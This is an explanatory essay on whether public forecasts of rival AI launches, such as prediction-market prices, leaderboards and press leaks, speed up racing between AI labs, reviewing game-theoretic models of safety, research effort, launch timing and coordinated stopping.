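# Do public forecasts of rivals' AI releases speed up the race between labs?

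## Release forecasts, racing and the causal question

A release forecast is any public estimate of when an AI lab will launch a model or how strong that model will be. A lab here is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the Chinese company Moonshot, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 anyone, including the people at rival labs who decide when to release their own models, can look up the odds on the date of OpenAI's next launch.

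The worry is that public forecasts speed up the race between labs. A lab that expects a rival to launch in two weeks may bring its own launch forward, cut its safety tests short or push its researchers to work faster. Forecasts could also slow the race, since a lab that learns its rival is months from launching has less reason to hurry. Labs that would like to slow down together also need some idea of what the others are doing, which public forecasts might provide. Whether any of this happens is an empirical question that is hard to answer because labs react to many other things at the same time.

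### Where release forecasts come from

On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Two of these markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, list contracts on AI launches and on which company leads. 吳 (2026) reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* that in mid-October 2026 Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best model at the end of the month, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%. Some contracts are on how well an unreleased model will perform. One, whose rules appear on Struct, is on the score that the next model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will get when it first appears on the Arena leaderboard.

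A leaderboard publicly ranks released models by benchmark score or users' votes. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), in October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A ranking like this becomes a forecast when readers use it to guess how far along each lab is.

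Press leaks tend to come late and with little detail. In early November 2026 the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI might release its next Astra and Sol models, plus one for cybersecurity, as soon as that Friday. 凤凰网's *OpenAI下一代模型或周五亮相，Astra、Sol等传闻细节仍有限* (2026) pointed out that the report had no version numbers, prices or benchmark scores.

Outside analysts also estimate who will launch when, who leads, and by how many months the others trail. Their estimates can differ a good deal from market prices, so a lab may find no single public view of which rival is ahead. For example, one Kalshi contract pays on whichever company tops the coding ranking of the benchmark LiveBench on 31 December 2026. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders in August were paying close to 60 cents for Anthropic, while an eight-member panel gave it 35% and put OpenAI slightly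 ahead at 36.7%.

Finally, companies announce their own plans. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, it promised to let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by 4 November. Only the company knows its schedule, but it also has reasons to make a release seem earlier or later than it plans.

### From a price to a probability

The price of a launch-date contract is a rough measure of traders' combined estimate of the chance of release by that date. On Kalshi, traders could buy a contract that paid one dollar if OpenAI released "a model called GPT-6 or greater" before 1 October 2026, and nothing otherwise. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) recorded a best offer to buy of 87 cents and a best offer to sell of 89 cents on the afternoon of 2 September. At the midpoint of 88 cents, a buyer expects to gain on average only if they put the chance of release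 above 88%. People who think release is likelier than that buy, which pushes the price up, and people who think it less likely sell, which pushes it down, until the two sides balance.

A market price gives only a rough probability because trading costs money. Kalshi's fee is 0.07 × number of contracts × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars. For 100 contracts at 88 cents, the total fee is 74 cents, which raises the buyer's break-even point to about 88.7%. The gap between buying and selling prices matters more when few people trade. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed one outcome at 65.5%, but a "yes" cost 68.3 cents and a "no" cost 37.3 cents, or 105.6 cents for a pair that pays one dollar. Buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents. The displayed 65.5% was the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3, and nobody could trade at that price.

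Launch-date contracts come in a series with successive deadlines, and a release that meets one deadline also meets all the later ones. Kalshi had two such series for the same OpenAI model. One paid only if the model was named GPT-6 or higher, while the other paid if OpenAI released the model it called Astra under any name.

| Released before | GPT-6 contract: bid–ask (midpoint), cents | Astra contract: bid–ask (midpoint), cents |
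|---|---|---|
| Mid-September (16th for GPT-6, 18th for Astra) | 84–89 (86.5) | 97–98 (97.5) |
| 1 October | 87–89 (88) | 98–99 (98.5) |
| 1 November | 92–94 (93) | 98–99 (98.5) |

Subtracting one rung from the next gives the chance of a launch between the two dates. On the GPT-6 ladder, 93 − 88 gives about 5% for October. Dividing the GPT-6 price of 88 by the Astra price of 98.5 gives about 89%, which Hari read as the traders' odds that the model would be named GPT-6. So nearly all the doubt in the 88-cent price was about the name. A rival that read that price as an 88% chance of a launch that month would have thought a launch less likely than the Astra ladder implied.

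OpenAI released the model the next day as GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). A buyer at 88 cents stood to make 12 cents, or a little over 11 after the fee. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quoted OpenAI's notice that access would begin with a limited set of organisations and reach paying customers over the following days. The GPT-6 contract did not count a closed beta, so the date a bet settles and the date a competitor's first customers switch may be several days apart.

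A rival would probably have learned little from these prices. The Astra contract for mid-September rose from 73 cents on the Monday night to 93 on the Wednesday morning. In between, on 1 September, OpenAI had published a post saying that its safeguards were good enough for release and that Astra would be "available soon", which any competitor could read. Bids on the GPT-6 contract for October rose from 19 cents at eleven on Wednesday morning to more than 80 by half past twelve. Hari found no statement from OpenAI to explain the swing and put it down to traders reacting to one another. The name did turn out to be GPT-6, so the buyers at noon were right, whether by luck, good judgement or inside knowledge, but a rival doesn't need to know a product's name to plan its own launch.

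### Racing and the three margins of acceleration

Racing means giving up safety, quality or time for preparation to be ahead of a rival. A lab that finishes its tests early and launches early is not racing, because it has given up none of these.

A forecast could speed up a lab in three ways. The lab could launch a finished model earlier, shorten its safety testing, or develop new capabilities faster, for example by moving staff and computing power into training or by starting the next training run sooner.

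People often conflate earlier releases, reduced safety testing and faster development, but these have quite different consequences. If a lab releases a model in June instead of July, the public gets it a month sooner, but the most advanced system in existence does not change, because the lab already had the model. The effect on safety depends on what the lab would have done in that month. Skipping a marketing campaign has almost no effect on safety, whereas skipping testing by outside experts means the model is released with less safety testing. Faster development brings forward the date at which a given capability first exists anywhere, and therefore the date by which safety research has to be ready.

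Events at OpenAI in August 2026 show how loosely launches and development can be connected. The company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after a security incident. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to Hari's chronology, but held back some even larger runs for future versions of Astra. It launched GPT-6 Astra six days after the restart, and no one could have inferred the pause from the launch date alone.

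The margins affect each other over time. An early launch brings in revenue and users that can help fund more training, and it shows competitors what is possible. But these effects take months and come from the launch itself, so they are hard to attribute to a contract that traded at 88 cents the day before.

### From a published forecast to a changed decision

A release forecast can speed up AI development or make it less safe only if someone publishes it, a lab learns something from it, the lab changes a decision as a result, and that change affects speed or safety.

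Each link can fail. A forecast may be published too late to be useful. The November leak about OpenAI gave rivals a day or two of warning, which was enough time to reschedule a blog post but far too little to redirect a training programme. A forecast may also be too noisy to act on, as when a price quadruples in a single morning.

The second link looks like the weakest, because a lab may already know more than the market does. Its staff have friends and former colleagues at the rival, the two labs share customers and suppliers, and the lab knows from its own work how long each stage of a model takes. Suppose a lab will drop a week of testing if it thinks the chance of a rival launch within two weeks is above 70%. Its own information suggests 60%, but it raises its estimate to 75% after seeing a market price, so it drops the week of testing. If its own information had already suggested 85%,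 the same price would not have changed its decision. A forecast can also have the opposite effect, if a lab that starts at 75% sees a low price, lowers its estimate to 60% and keeps the week of testing.

The third link can also break if a lab changes its mind about a rival but can't do much in response. Its model may not be ready, its computing power may be fully booked, or it may have committed to a testing schedule. The fourth link breaks when a lab brings a launch forward but saves the time by shortening something that can be shortened without harm.

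The relevant comparison is between what the lab did and what it would have done with only its private information. Comparing it with a lab that knows nothing about its rivals would exaggerate the effect, because no such lab exists. The effect also depends on which public information is removed. Without any leaks, prices, rankings or announcements, a lab might be much less certain about its rivals. But if only the Astra contract were removed and OpenAI's post of 1 September remained, it is hard to see what a competitor would have done differently. The effect of prediction markets could therefore be close to zero even if the effect of all public information together were large.

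Nobody observes that alternative directly. A lab makes each launch decision once, with the forecasts in view, and seldom explains afterwards what tipped it.

### What else moves launch dates

Labs can launch early, or close together, for reasons other than forecasts. They buy much of their computing power from the same few suppliers, so when a new generation of chips arrives, several labs can finish training at about the same time. Companies also want something to show at their developer conferences, so two with conferences in the same month will look as if they are chasing each other.

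Pressure from investors and customers can also affect when labs release models. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, and OpenAI announced its own filing about ten days later. Around the same time, The Information reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI would release GPT-5.6 that month; 智东西's *OpenAI被曝本月将发GPT-5.6，奥尔特曼预估一年内完成IPO* (2026) covered the leak and the filing together. A preview appeared on 26 June. A company preparing to sell shares has its own reasons to want a new flagship product, so the timing doesn't show that the leak, or fear of Anthropic, set the date. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that corporate IT teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch providers. A lab that falls behind in that market can lose business quickly, with or without public forecasts.

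Actual launches are the most troublesome confounder. When a rival launches, a lab may hurry out its answer, and the odds also move. 吳 reported that Meta's chance in the October contract on Polymarket rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it launched its Muse Wonder models. A researcher who saw the price move and then saw a competitor launch might think the price move had caused the competitor's launch, when Meta's launch had caused both. A reaction to a forecast has to begin before the predicted launch. Causation can also run the other way. If a lab decides to launch early and word gets out, that decision raises the price before the launch.

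### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a prediction that starts out false and comes true through the behaviour it provokes. In his first example, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Another example is close to the fear about AI labs. Two nations believe that war is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring about the war. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case, the "suicidal" prophecy, which fails because people act on it.

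A release forecast can lead labs to act as predicted or to act differently. If labs generally believe that all of them are speeding up, each may speed up too. But a forecast that one lab will launch on a certain day may prompt that lab to pick another day, to keep the element of surprise. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and those who do the reverse "hermits". People who join a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to take it are hermits. A lab could be either at different times. It is a tracker when it hurries because its rival is hurrying, and a hermit when it avoids launching in the week its rival will get all the press. The model applies only loosely to AI labs, because it assumes a crowd in which no individual can noticeably affect another,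 and there are only a handful of leading labs.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that, under certain conditions, a published forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. If *P* is the published prediction and *R*(*P*) is the outcome after people have reacted to it, a correct prediction is a value *P*\* for which *R*(*P*\*) = *P*\*. Such a value always exists if *R* is continuous and bounded, meaning that small changes in the forecast produce small changes in the outcome and the outcome stays within limits.

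In an invented example, a lab would launch on day 75 if nobody published a forecast. If someone publishes a forecast of day *P*, the lab's rivals adjust to it, the lab adjusts to them, and it launches on day 30 + *P*/2. A forecaster who publishes an honest private estimate of day 75 looks mistaken, because the lab then launches on day 67 or 68. A forecaster who publishes day 60 is exactly right, because 30 + 60/2 = 60, but that forecast has made the launch fifteen days earlier. The accuracy of forecasts is therefore no evidence of whether they affect launch dates.

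To find *P*\*, the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera notes. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. The same could happen with labs, because a small change in the forecast may cause a large change in the release date. Suppose a lab wants to surprise the public, so it launches on day 45 if the public expects the launch on day 60 or later, and on day 75 if the public expects it sooner. Then any published date that the public believes will be wrong.

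## Models of what a lab does when it learns how close its rival is

In the invented example of a lab that launches on day 30 + *P*/2, the lab's reaction to the forecast was an assumption. Game theorists have derived such reactions from what competitors want and what they know about one another. Different models cover safety, research effort and launch dates, the three margins of acceleration. The models compare competitors who know each other's true position with competitors who don't, and none includes a prediction market or a leaderboard. A forecast is a poor substitute for knowing a rival's true position, because it may be wrong and a lab may not believe it.

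### Safety when everyone knows the gap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

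A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model under three conditions. With no information, teams don't even know their own capability. With private information, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With public information, each team knows every team's capability.

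In the public case, suppose there are two teams and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the losing team. Or it can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which makes its win worth about *s* − Δ. Overtaking is the better choice if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that gives the other team no reason to overtake, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

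When enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.5, the winner's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With a lead of 0.1, the safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If both teams think the lead is 0.5 and a public forecast then convinces them it is 0.1, the winner's safety level falls by 0.4, the same amount as the believed lead. When enmity is 0.5, the same forecast would reduce the winner's safety level by more, from 1 to 0.2, but the winner would be safer than at enmity 1 both before and after the forecast.

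That use of the formula is only an illustration, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams know the gap exactly and that each knows the other knows it. A forecast that only one team believes can have a quite different effect. Suppose the true lead is 0.1 and enmity is 1, but the leader believes a forecast that puts its lead at 0.5. It then sets its safety level at 0.5. If the rival knows the true gap and sees the leader's mistake, it can overtake the leader with a safety level just under 0.4. The winner is then almost four times as safe as it would have been if both teams had known the gap.

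For labs the relevant comparison is between private and public information, since a lab knows roughly how good its own models are. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Publishing every team's capability makes a disaster more likely in the second row and less likely in the third, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less relative to cutting corners. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, so a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if the runner-up is close. As *µ* grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so public information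 eventually becomes more dangerous.

### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that certainty with a probability. Their competitors are states, but most of the set-up is the same. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores, the first competitor wins with probability

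exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 both labs are equally likely to win, and as *m* grows the lab with the higher score becomes almost certain to win. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of winning at *m* = 1, about 65% at *m* = 6 and 99.3% at *m* = 50.

This changes what two evenly matched labs do. Suppose both start at full safety with enmity 1, so each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lab cuts its safety to 0.9, its score rises by 0.1. At *m* = 1, its expected payoff falls to 0.525 × 0.9, or 0.47. At *m* = 6, its expected payoff rises to 0.646 × 0.9, or 0.58, and the other lab then has reason to cut its safety too.

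Two level labs stop undercutting each other when safety *s* falls to 2/*m*, which is a third at *m* = 6 and 0.04 at *m* = 50. At that point, the gain from a further small cut equals the loss. A cut of size *d* raises the chance of winning by *md*/4, which is worth *s* × *md*/4, but it lowers the payoff by *d* in the half of cases where the lab would have won anyway, an expected loss of *d*/2. If *m* is 2 or less, both labs stay at full safety even though they know they are level. Armstrong's formula gives level teams no safety at all.

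In simulations with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information safer than private information until *m* reached 6, and more dangerous above that. The added danger from public information doesn't keep growing as *m* rises above 6, at least at those settings. If the higher score always wins, Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or public.

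Private information is dangerous in less decisive races because a competitor that thinks it is behind takes risks to catch up, and nothing corrects the belief if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. The Soviet leadership boasted about its missile production, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. The paper's example of public information setting off a race between close competitors is Sputnik, after which the United States revived a delayed satellite programme and reached orbit within four months. The missile race is the better parallel for a release forecast, because the Air Force was estimating what a rival would soon have, whereas Sputnik had already been launched. Emery-Xu and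 colleagues picked both cases to illustrate the model, and neither tests it.

In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI labs regularly published their capability results and still invested heavily in safety, which Armstrong's model would not predict. Uncertainty about the technology is one explanation. Labs might also spend on safety because customers and regulators want it, so their behaviour isn't enough to determine *m*. They also warned readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

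A lead in one round of model releases seems to be worth little, since corporate customers keep themselves free to switch. But a lab that expects AI to start improving itself may think a lead of a few months will decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the danger, because competitors who overestimate the value of a small lead will give up too much safety for it. Public forecasts could do harm by encouraging this overestimate, even if they were accurate about who is ahead.

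The basic model counts only the winner's safety, even though a lab that comes second still releases its AI. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, competitors with high enmity became less careful under all three information conditions, because each now got only part of the benefit of its own caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe. It finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, so news that the laggard is catching up could be a good sign when the rivals are bitter enemies.

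Labs can also learn from forecasts how near the finish is, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the effect of that separately. Developers in the model copy whichever strategy does best. Those who skip safety precautions move 1.5 times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The prize for finishing is 10,000, and developers share a benefit of 4 in each round along the way. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and skipping safety becomes the norm unless the chance of a setback is above about 78%. When that chance is between 33% and 78%, everyone ends up worse off than if all had been careful. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and careful developers mostly do better. So a forecast that powerful AI is close could encourage labs to cut corners even if it contained nothing about which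 lab was ahead.

### Research effort in patent races

Economists have studied the development margin since the 1980s through patent races, in which the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers a patent that would repay one firm's research but not two firms'. If the firm behind can never get ahead, it quits at once, however small the gap, because both firms know that the leader will outlast it. It quits even though it could still have made the discovery first by luck. Economists call this preemption too, but here the word means driving a rival out by being ahead of it, rather than moving early for fear that a rival will move first.

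In another version of the model, each firm learns of its rival's progress one period late. In each period a firm can rest, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost of one. When the firms are level, both take two steps. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. If the gap is a single step, each firm has to make its choices unpredictable to the other.

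Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 10 and a sprint costs 25, with the leader one step from the finish and the follower two. In equilibrium, the leader sprints half the time, while the follower sprints 30% of the time and otherwise gives up. If the leader never sprinted, the follower could draw level before the leader noticed, because news of the follower's progress arrives late. As that delay shrinks to zero, even the smallest lead ends the race.

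When one firm is ahead, faster news about a rival reduces research effort, whereas people fear that release forecasts will increase it. This is the discouragement effect, in which a competitor gives up because it knows it is behind.

The effect is milder in later models, which give chance a larger role in research. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. If labs behave like these firms, a forecast speeds up development at both labs when it makes them think the gap is smaller than they had believed, and slows it when it makes them think the gap is larger.

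AI labs should be harder to discourage than firms in a patent race. The runner-up for a patent gets nothing, whereas the second-best AI lab still has paying customers and may have the best model a few months later. These models' predictions about firms that are nearly level apply best to AI labs, because such firms compete hard even when the prize is smaller than a whole market.

### Launch dates and secrecy

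A lab that already has a model has to decide whether to launch it or keep improving it. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied the same decision for a firm with a patentable invention. In their model, each firm's invention gains value in random jumps that its rival can't see. Either firm can file for a patent at any time, which ends the race and gives the filer an advantage.

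Each firm files for a patent once its invention is worth more than a certain threshold. The threshold falls over time, because a rival that has been working in silence for a long time has probably made progress and may be about to file.

When both firms can see each other's progress, a firm that sees its rival nearly ready files for a patent a little sooner. The rival expects this and files sooner still, which leads the first firm to shorten its wait again. From the start, the firms are as ready to file as they would be under secrecy only after a very long time. Public information allows several equilibria, but even in the equilibrium where the firms wait longest, the race is shorter on average than under secrecy. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy delays disclosure, and that firms become more eager to patent minor advances when their results are more likely to leak.

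Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, reached a compatible result for firms that don't know whether they have a competitor. Private information tends to reduce what these firms waste by trying to enter first.

Of all these models, Hopenhayn and Squintani's comes closest to the worry about release forecasts. It implies that if labs learn from forecasts that their rivals are nearly ready, they will launch earlier, with less finished AI systems. But the model compares seeing none of a rival's progress with seeing all of it at every moment, and a prediction market's price moves a lab only a small part of the way from one to the other. The result is also an average. Because the proof limits only the two firms' combined progress, a firm could still wait longer than it would under secrecy if it saw that its rival had made no progress.

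Hopenhayn and Squintani also worked out when the firms would file if they were a single team sharing the proceeds. Late in the race, the team would wait for better inventions than competing firms would, even if those firms had full secrecy. The competing firms in their model cannot agree to wait, unlike the labs in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 models of stopping together.

### A 2026 preprint on AI launches

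*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this kind of model to AI labs. Two labs start work at time 0, and an AI system's quality after time *t* is 1 − exp(−*t*), so it improves quickly at first and then levels off. Lower-quality systems do more harm to society. The first lab to launch gets 70% of the market, and both labs discount future income.

A lab with no competitor would launch at time 2.40, when its model has reached 91% of the highest possible quality. Society would prefer a slightly later launch, at 2.64. With two labs, the first launch comes at 0.38, when quality is only 32%. Most of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64 therefore comes from the fear of being second, and little of it from the labs' indifference to harm. The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption that the first lab to launch gets 70% of the market. If it got 55%, the first launch would come at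 about 1.05.

The preprint lists seven predictions:

- Launches cluster together.
- The gaps between launches shrink as more labs reach the frontier.
- Labs launch earlier in markets where customers find it hard to switch.
- Patient labs are more willing to make voluntary safety commitments, but the commitments weaken under competition.
- A lab with a big improvement waits longer than a lab with a marginal one.
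- Development cycles are longer when there are fewer competitors.
- Compulsory waiting periods before launch make labs announce earlier and release worse models.

This preprint deserves very little weight. It has one author, is marked "preliminary and incomplete", and has not been peer reviewed. It also wrongly describes Armstrong's model as a game between two players with two choices each. The model allows any number of teams, and each team chooses its level of safety from a continuous range.

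The preprint's prediction of clustering also doesn't follow from its own equations. Once one lab has launched at 0.38, the other does best to wait until 2.40, for a payoff of about 0.21, compared with 0.15 if it launches alongside the first. So the model predicts widely separated launches, and clustering in the actual release dates would be evidence against it.

The seventh prediction rests on an algebraic error. A compulsory delay shrinks both sides of the equation that fixes the announcement date by the same factor, so the factor cancels and labs should announce at 0.38, when they would otherwise have launched. Qi subtracts the length of the delay from that date, and this subtraction produces the worse models.

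The remaining point, that an advantage from being first leads to earlier launches, was already in economic models from the 1980s. The labs in Qi's model also know everything about each other from the start, so the preprint does not compare labs that have forecasts with labs that don't.

### Why a lab might give a public number too much weight

All these models leave open how much a lab with its own sources would rely on a public forecast. A lab that only wants to be right should weight each source by its precision, meaning how tightly that source's estimates cluster around the truth. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) showed that people who also want to match what others do will give a public signal more weight than its precision alone would justify.

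In their model each person chooses an action that is partly a best guess at the truth and partly a best guess at the average action of everyone else. The coordination motive *r* is the share of the second part. A private signal helps only with the truth. A public signal helps with both, because everyone else has seen it too. If the public signal has precision *p* and each private signal has precision *q*, the weight on the public signal is

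*p* / [*p* + *q*(1 − *r*)].

With *p* = *q* = 1 and no coordination motive, each signal gets a weight of one half. With *r* = 0.5, the public signal gets 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, although it is no more accurate than before.

Suppose a prediction market forecasts a rival's launch in 10 days, while a lab's own sources, which are equally reliable, suggest 30. If the lab cared only about predicting the launch date correctly, it would plan for day 20. If it also wants to move when other labs do, and gives that goal a weight *r* of 0.5, it plans for about day 17. The other labs also give the market forecast extra weight, so an error in it shifts all their plans in the same direction, whereas errors in their private sources would tend to cancel out.

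The effect is weaker if labs know much more than the market does. If private information is nine times as precise as the price, the price should get a weight of 10%, and a coordination motive (*r*) of 0.5 raises that to 18%. A lab that prefers to avoid its rivals' launch dates, a "hermit" in Palacio-Vera's terms, has a negative *r* and gives the public number too little weight. With equal precision and *r* = −0.5, the weight is 40% instead of 50%. Morris and Shin's model, like Palacio-Vera's, assumes a large crowd, so it fits the labs only loosely.

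Morris and Shin found that better public information can raise or lower welfare when people also have private information, so public forecasts don't necessarily leave labs worse off. In their model, the expected squared error of people's actions is [*p* + *q*(1 − *r*)²] / [*p* + *q*(1 − *r*)]², where *p* is the precision of the public signal, *q* is the precision of each person's private signal, and *r* is the weight people put on matching each other's actions. Making the public signal more precise increases the error only if *p* is below *q*(1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1), which requires *r* to be above one half and *p* to be less than an eighth of *q*. Both could be true of AI labs, whose inside information may be far better than any market price. If the price were a tenth as precise as a lab's own sources, making it slightly more precise would lead to worse decisions for any *r* between about 0.64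 and 0.86.

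## Models of when labs can stop together

A lab that wants to slow down needs to know whether its rivals would slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh wrote two papers about this in 2026. *Racing to Ruin*, from July, models firms that can stop for good, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, models firms that can choose a slower speed. In both, a disaster would end every firm's profits, so each firm has a selfish reason to want its rival to slow down. It may slow down itself if the rival will notice and follow. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, each team sets its safety level once, so one team's caution can't prompt another's.

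### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that scale up a technology at the same speed. Each can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Disaster can strike until both firms have stopped, and the rate at which it strikes is called the hazard.

Suppose each firm immediately sees when the other stops. If one stops, the other weighs the extra profit from going further against the hazard. Early in the race the profit is larger, so it continues alone, but beyond a certain point the hazard is larger and it stops too. A firm that has reached this point can therefore end the danger by stopping, without giving its rival any lead. In every equilibrium, both firms have stopped by this point.

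In one of the paper's examples, the hazard after *t* units of scaling is 0.2 × exp(0.4*t*). A firm that is level with its rival gains profit at a rate of 0.8 per unit of scaling, of which 0.3 comes from a more valuable market and 0.5 from taking market share. The race can go no further than *t* = 3.47, where the hazard reaches 0.8. If the firms could sign a contract to stop together, neither would gain market share by scaling, so they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, at *t* = 1.01. Instant observation keeps the race finite, but the race can still go more than three times as far as would be best for the two firms.

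### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that hasn't heard keeps scaling, so the one that stopped falls further behind and could still suffer a disaster. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

In their main example, a firm's profit is exp(*a* × own technology − *b* × rival's technology), with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25. The discount rate *r* is 0.1, and the hazard *λ* is constant at 1, which is so high that firms with instant news would stop immediately. As a multiple of a firm's current rate of profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

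- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never finds out.

The value of stopping first is between 0.74 and 10, depending on how quickly the other firm learns of it. It equals the value of racing forever when the average delay is (*λ* − *a* + *b*)/(*ra*), which is 15 units of time. If the delay is longer, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, but there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

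Fifteen units is a long delay when the race ends in disaster after one unit on average. The news has only about a 6% chance of reaching the rival before the disaster, but safety is worth so much more than the race that the gamble still breaks even. At a hazard of 0.6, the benefit of ending the race is smaller, and the longest tolerable delay falls to 7 units.

With faster news, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in this example, but the firms may still overshoot the ceiling. Each would rather the other stopped first, because a firm that continues after its rival stops gets ahead until the news arrives, so both keep going for a while. That advantage lasts only as long as the delay, but both firms risk disaster the whole time they keep going. The expected overshoot therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

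### Trust, and why faster news can make things worse

In the model so far, each firm is certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then add a "crazy" type of firm that never stops, whatever it learns. Trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

In the example, if news takes two units of time on average to arrive, there are three ranges of trust with different outcomes. When trust is below 8.7%, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop together at once and another in which they race forever because neither is willing to stop first. Above 17.4%, a firm does better by stopping first if its rival seems too likely to keep racing. This limits the chance that two rational firms race forever to at most 24% when trust is 30%, and at most 4% when trust is 50%. The 8.7% and 17.4%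 thresholds are low only because racing is worth so little in the example.

Faster news moves the boundaries between the zones in opposite directions. The formulas give these results:

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Outcome when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping together is possible |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Every equilibrium is a race |
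| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first can pay |

A firm that stops first is betting that its rival will follow. When news travels faster, a rational rival follows sooner, so stopping first requires less trust.

When firms plan to stop together on a set date, each is tempted to continue briefly to check that the other has stopped. Checking is more dangerous when news travels slowly, because the firm has to risk disaster for a long time before it learns anything. When news travels fast, the risk is brief enough that each firm waits to see the other stop, and neither does.

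At 8.3% trust, stopping together is possible if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, and a firm can benefit from stopping first if it is shorter than about 0.56. Between those two delays, every equilibrium is a race. Even at a delay of 0.5, two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%. With instant news, that limit falls to 30%. When trust is below 4.7%, the firms race forever even with instant news.

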